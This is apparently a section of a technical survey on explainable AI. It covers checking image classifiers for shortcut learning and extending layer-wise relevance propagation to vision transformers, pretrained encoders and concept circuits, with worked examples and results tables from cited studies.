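A hypothesis based on a heatmap should name a feature, not just a region. Relevance along the edge of a skull-stripped brain could mean that the network uses the boundary drawn by the software, or that it uses the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. An auditor who writes down both possibilities can look for an experiment that distinguishes them.

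That experiment should change the suspected feature and keep the network the same. The Graz researchers retrained their networks on altered scans, which shows what information is sufficient for the task but not what the original network used. They could also have moved the boundary outwards by a few voxels in the test scans and recorded the original network's scores. If the scores changed while the cortex stayed the same, the boundary would be at least part of the explanation.

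The next step is to measure accuracy on data in which the feature no longer correlates with the label, which shows how much the shortcut matters in practice. Scans from another hospital are useful but may not be enough, because they can contain the same correlation. Delzer and Bender's balanced test sets measure the effect more directly, but building them requires knowing what the shortcut is.

A repaired network needs the same experiment and the same test again. A heatmap that no longer marks the shortcut is weak evidence that the repair worked, because a network can be changed to produce almost any heatmap while its predictions stay the same, as Anders and colleagues point out.

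Recent advice for pathology asks for similar evidence. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, surveyed more than 100 studies and recommend that researchers:

- report the propagation rules and parameters they used for LRP
- change the highlighted region and measure the effect before claiming that it drives the prediction
- use at least one method based on gradients and one based on altering the image, and describe where they disagree
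- check whether explanations stay consistent across hospitals, scanners and tissue stains

They advise against blacking regions out, because a black patch doesn't look like tissue and may itself affect the prediction. Blurring the region, filling it in from the surrounding tissue or varying its colour is more realistic. They also argue that agreement between methods strengthens the evidence, but this is true only if the methods don't share a weakness, such as a tendency to mark strong edges.

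Innani and colleagues would adjust these demands to the risk. Heatmaps alone may be enough for a tool that sorts slides before a pathologist sees them, while high-risk uses should require several methods and tests at several sites. They also cite a panel of 37 experts on AI-based biomarkers that rated performance and generalisability as essential but explanations only as recommended. Comparing accuracy across known groups can reveal a shortcut without a heatmap, so explanations are most useful when nobody yet knows which groups to compare.

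Delzer and Bender's results suggest that a report on a repaired classifier should also state where the group labels came from, how many versions the developers compared, and how many images the smallest group contained. A network that is right only half the time will score 100% on a group of two images in one test out of four.

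## Transformer classifiers: relevance through attention

LRP's standard rules suit networks made of weighted sums and ReLUs, but many newer image classifiers are transformers. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches, typically 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector called a token. Attention layers move information between tokens, and other layers process each token separately. Many ViTs add a class token, which gathers information from the whole image for the final prediction.

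### Why the standard rules fail

In an attention layer, each token produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the other's value the first token takes in. With these vectors as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the layer computes

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

O = AV

where d is the length of a key. The softmax converts a row of scores x₁, …, x_N into positive weights that add up to 1, with sᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σₖ exp(xₖ).

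The epsilon rule is designed for activations multiplied by fixed weights, but in the product AV both factors depend on the image. Applying the rule to V with A held fixed, and then to A with V held fixed, would double the total relevance, because each factor would receive all of it.

The softmax causes a different problem. Each attention weight depends on all N scores and is still 1/N when they are all zero, as if the softmax had a hidden bias. Some earlier methods still passed all the relevance on to the scores. A score near zero could then have a large relevance, and the next step of the backward pass divides by that score. In one example with the language model LLaMA 2, this produced relevances of around 10¹⁵.

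Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's activations and divides by their standard deviation. Unlike the constants in batch normalisation, this divisor changes with the image. If all the activations double, so does the divisor, and the output stays the same. The slope in the direction of this scaling is therefore zero, so gradient times input sums to almost zero.

*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and layer normalisation as the main causes of unreliable explanations. To fix this, it treats the attention weights and the layer normalisation divisor as constants in the backward pass. AV then becomes a weighted sum of the values with fixed weights, and relevance passes through the division unchanged. However, no relevance reaches the queries and keys, so the explanation doesn't show why the network attended to one patch more than another.

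### Splitting relevance between two tokens

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, keep the constant divisor but also propagate relevance through the attention weights. They give half the relevance of each product AⱼᵢVᵢₚ to the weight and half to the value. This is also the Shapley split if zero represents an absent factor, because the product is zero unless both factors are present. The relevance of a weight is

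R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ Rⱼₚ / (2Oⱼₚ)

For the softmax, they use a Taylor expansion at the actual scores, which gives

R(xᵢ) = xᵢ (R(sᵢ) − sᵢ Σⱼ R(sⱼ))

Suppose a token attends to two tokens with weights 0.75 and 0.25, and the values are the single numbers 4 and 8. The output is 3 + 2 = 5. If its relevance is also 5, the methods divide it as follows:

| Method | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Value 1 | Value 2 | Total |
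|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon rule on each factor | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Constant attention weights | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 5 |

Scores of about 1.10 and 0 produce these weights. AttnLRP gives the first score a relevance of 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5) ≈ −0.41 and the second score none. The negative sign makes sense because raising the first score would shift attention from the value 8 to the value 4 and lower the output. The weights had a total relevance of 2.5, so the softmax's hidden bias absorbs the difference of 2.91.

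Adding 1 to both scores would leave the attention weights and the output unchanged, but the relevances of the scores would become −0.79 and 0.38. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore get different explanations of their attention.

### How faithful AttnLRP was in 2024

Achtibat and colleagues measured faithfulness by removing pixels or words in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and recording the score after each step. The area between the two score curves is large when an explanation ranks the inputs well. For the ViT, they used 3,200 ImageNet photographs.

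| Method | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2, film reviews | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |
| Constant weights, gamma rule | 6.06 | – | – |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | – | – |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Constant weights, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
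| Random order | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by removing many combinations of image regions. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers.

AttnLRP did best in all three tests, but the new attention rules contributed little to its success on images. With attention weights held constant, replacing the epsilon rule with the gamma rule raised the ViT score from 2.53 to 6.06. Propagating relevance through attention added only 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax in ViTs when speed matters. They chose the gamma settings with removal tests and warn that other models may need different ones.

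The new rules mattered more for language models. In Mixtral, which routes each token through a few of its subnetworks, the word assigned the most relevance was part of the correct answer 50% of the time with the older rules. New rules for attention raised this to 70%, rules for layers that multiply two activations to 78%, and rules for the routing between subnetworks to 96%.

AttnLRP also assigns relevance to hidden neurons, and CRP needs these relevance scores. In the language model Phi-1.5, AttnLRP identified a neuron related to cold places as important for completing "Ice bears live in the" with "Arctic". Switching this neuron off and strongly activating one for sweets made the model place the bears in a candy store.

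### Later tests and a failure that heatmaps hide

*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, September 2026) reported that AttnLRP's softmax rule retained 0.29 of the relevance, while treating the attention weights as constant retained 0.82. This agrees with the two-token example, where the hidden bias absorbed more relevance than the weights had. Achtibat and colleagues count the bias's share as conserved, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as conserved. Losing relevance does not necessarily make a ranking worse, since AttnLRP did slightly better on the removal test.

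A more serious problem occurs in hierarchical transformers, which merge patches or restrict attention to small windows. AttnLRP has no rules for some of their operations, and a simple extension uses plain gradients for these. Nishankar and colleagues found that, with this extension, the total relevance at the input dropped to zero in four networks and rose to 3.08 times the class score in a fifth. A normalisation layer without its own rule can cause the drop to zero, as explained above.

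This software error was not visible in the heatmaps. A map that sums to zero still has a brightest pixel, and that pixel was on the object in 80% to 98% of images. Checking whether relevance is conserved exposes this kind of error.

HiLRP adds rules for the missing operations and stops if a normalisation layer has bypassed its rule. Its heatmaps still contain only 13% to 77% of the class score in these five networks, mostly because of the gamma rule in the first layers. For EfficientViT-B2, its rankings correlated with estimated Shapley values at 0.417, compared with 0.077 for Grad-CAM. For the other two networks in this comparison, HiLRP and Grad-CAM were too close to separate with 50 images.

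Nishankar and colleagues also found that Faithfulness Correlation, a common test based on masking, could not distinguish good explanations from bad ones in these networks. Masking a region often barely changes a robust ViT's score. Removing pixels step by step until none are left, as in the AttnLRP tests, does separate the methods.

Transformers add information about each token's place in the sequence or image, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025) points out that earlier versions of LRP also ignored the relevance of this information. An auditor using them to study a watermark that always appears in one corner could miss part of the evidence. LRP has since compared well with other methods. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) masked the genes ranked as relevant and found LRP the most faithful method for every model tested.

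### DynamicLRP: one rule for each operation

Most LRP software attaches rules to whole layers, so a new type of layer needs new code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) attaches them to basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Its method, DynamicLRP, works backwards through the computation graph of these operations that deep learning libraries already record to calculate gradients.

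The graph doesn't always contain the numbers that LRP needs. For c = a + b, the gradient is 1 for both inputs, so the library doesn't need to store a and b, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance of c. DynamicLRP creates a placeholder, which Lee and Millan Arias call a promise, and continues backwards until it reaches stored values from which it can recalculate a and b. It then divides the relevance and applies the steps it had postponed.

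One rule for addition divides relevance between the inputs in proportion to their absolute values. If a = 3, b = −1 and the relevance of their sum is 2, a receives 1.5 and b receives 0.5, whereas the basic rule gives them 3 and −1. The total is the same, but b now looks like evidence for the class instead of evidence against it. This matters in transformers because every skip connection ends in an addition.

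With rules for 47 operations, DynamicLRP covered 99.92% of the 31,465 graph nodes in 15 models, which included image, speech and language models. Coverage means only that a rule exists. The removal tests give some evidence of faithfulness, with the area between the curves again as the score:

| Network and method | Score | Iterations per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, DynamicLRP | 1.46 | 9.74 | 1.6 GB |
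| ViT-B/16, AttnLRP | 1.46 | 6.02 | 0.96 GB |
| VGG16, DynamicLRP | 1.77 | 21.79 | 2.3 GB |
| VGG16, LRP in the Zennit library | 1.69 | 29.41 | 1.4 GB |

The equal scores on the ViT are unsurprising because Lee and Millan Arias set up DynamicLRP to behave like AttnLRP and skipped the softmax. The result is better evidence that the software works than that any new rule does. DynamicLRP used about 65% more memory on both networks, and was faster on one and slower on the other. Its main benefit is that an auditor can explain a new architecture's predictions without writing code specific to that architecture, though the choice of rules still needs testing.

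### Shortcuts inherited from pretraining

Developers often start from an encoder that someone else has trained on a large collection of images without class labels. The encoder turns each image into a vector, called its representation, and the developers train a small classifier on these vectors. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) audited four such encoders. All four were versions of the convolutional network ResNet-50, but a classifier can inherit a shortcut from a transformer encoder in the same way.

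An encoder has no class score to explain, so they explained the similarity of two images instead. The similarity is the dot product of the representations, and their method, BiLRP, divides it among pairs of features, one from each image:

BiLRP = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′))

Φₖ is the k-th number in the representation, and ⊗ multiplies every relevance in one heatmap by every relevance in the other. Suppose that for both images the first number is 3, entirely because of printed text, and the second is 1, because of the lungs. The similarity is 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10, and BiLRP assigns 9 of it to the text in one image paired with the text in the other.

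PubMedCLIP, an encoder trained on medical images and captions, showed this pattern. It represented pairs of X-rays from COVID-19 patients as similar largely because both had written annotations. A COVID-19 classifier built on the encoder had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%. The classifier was correct on every test image from one large hospital collection, but it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the COVID-negative cases from a more varied collection. That rate is imprecise because there were only 25 such cases.

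The other encoders used different shortcuts. CLIP relied on a logo in the corner of garbage truck photographs. Text and faces help it match images with their captions. In pictures of fish, SimCLR and Barlow Twins responded to the people holding the fish. These two encoders learn to match different crops of the same photograph, and a person in the middle is a reliable cue for that.

The small classifier receives only the representation, so it can't recover anything the encoder has left out. It also tends to use whatever the encoder has amplified. Suppose a feature for people typically has a size of 10 and one for fish scales a size of 0.1. To change the score by 1, the classifier needs a weight of 0.1 on people or 10 on scales. Training usually starts from small weights, so even a mild correlation between people and one kind of fish can make the people feature easier to learn.

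Kauffmann and colleagues measured the effect with linear classifiers for 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. They pasted the logo onto every truck image, and for fish they kept only images with people and rebalanced the classes. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
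| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The losses match the audit, with the logo affecting CLIP and the people affecting SimCLR and Barlow Twins most. The researchers then removed the channels in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text. Accuracy on trucks with the logo rose to 85.0%, and accuracy on the original images was 85.2%. Repairing the encoder could protect every classifier built on it, but they report this repair for only one task. A classifier that has to read road signs might need the channels they removed.

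### Concept circuits in vision transformers

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) look for shortcuts in the connections between learned features. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. At each layer, it converts the input of the ViT's per-token network into a few active features out of 6,144. It then approximates that network's output using the features from that layer and all earlier layers.

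The transcoder's fixed weights show how strongly one feature can drive another. Many of these weights connect features that are rarely active together, so the researchers multiply each weight by the fraction of cases in which both features are active. A weight of 10 becomes 0.1 if the two features are active together 1% of the time, while a weight of 2 becomes 0.6 if they are active together 30% of the time. The resulting graph is the global concept circuit. This correction depends on the dataset, although the researchers describe the circuit as independent of the input.

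They also build a circuit for each image, using a method close to relevance propagation. The strength of a link from one feature to another is gradient times input. They sum these links over all positions, much as CRP does for its composition graphs. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradients in this kind of analysis with LRP's propagation coefficients and reports more faithful results. Unlike AttnLRP, the transcoder captures attention only indirectly, and it approximates the network instead of dividing its actual score.

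To find shortcuts, Chen and colleagues choose the feature with the most influence on a class, then look for features that are strongly connected to it but rarely active in images of that class. They use images from three datasets to reduce the bias of any single one. In a ViT trained on ImageNet, the method flagged "graffiti" for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds.

The search needs no labels for the shortcuts, but a person still has to name the features. The search also treats rare features as spurious and common ones as genuine causes. It would therefore miss a shortcut that is common in all three datasets, as people are in pictures of surfboards, and it could mistake a rare but legitimate feature, such as an unusual type of freight car door, for a shortcut.

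Both flagged examples match shortcuts that other researchers had already found in ImageNet, which is encouraging but covers only two classes. Chen and colleagues also tested whether strong connections matter in general. For 50 classes, they replaced the ten most strongly connected features with their average activations:

| Model | Original accuracy | Random features replaced | Features with strong connections replaced |
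|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| ViT trained with labels | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

The strong connections identify features that the models need, but the test doesn't show that the rarely active ones are shortcuts. One could test this by painting graffiti onto other railway wagons and checking whether the "freight car" score rises.

They also repaired a classifier built on CLIP, using Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. They compared the circuits for the two backgrounds, kept the features that appeared in both, and replaced the rest with their average values. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%, and accuracy for landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. This step required images sorted by background, so it did use annotation.

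We can't tell from the accuracies for the two reported groups whether the classifier now ignores the background or predicts "waterbird" more often. Replacing random features had the opposite effect, with accuracies of 22% for waterbirds and 100% for landbirds, so an intervention can shift the balance between the two predictions without removing a shortcut. The accuracy for landbirds on water backgrounds would help distinguish the two explanations.
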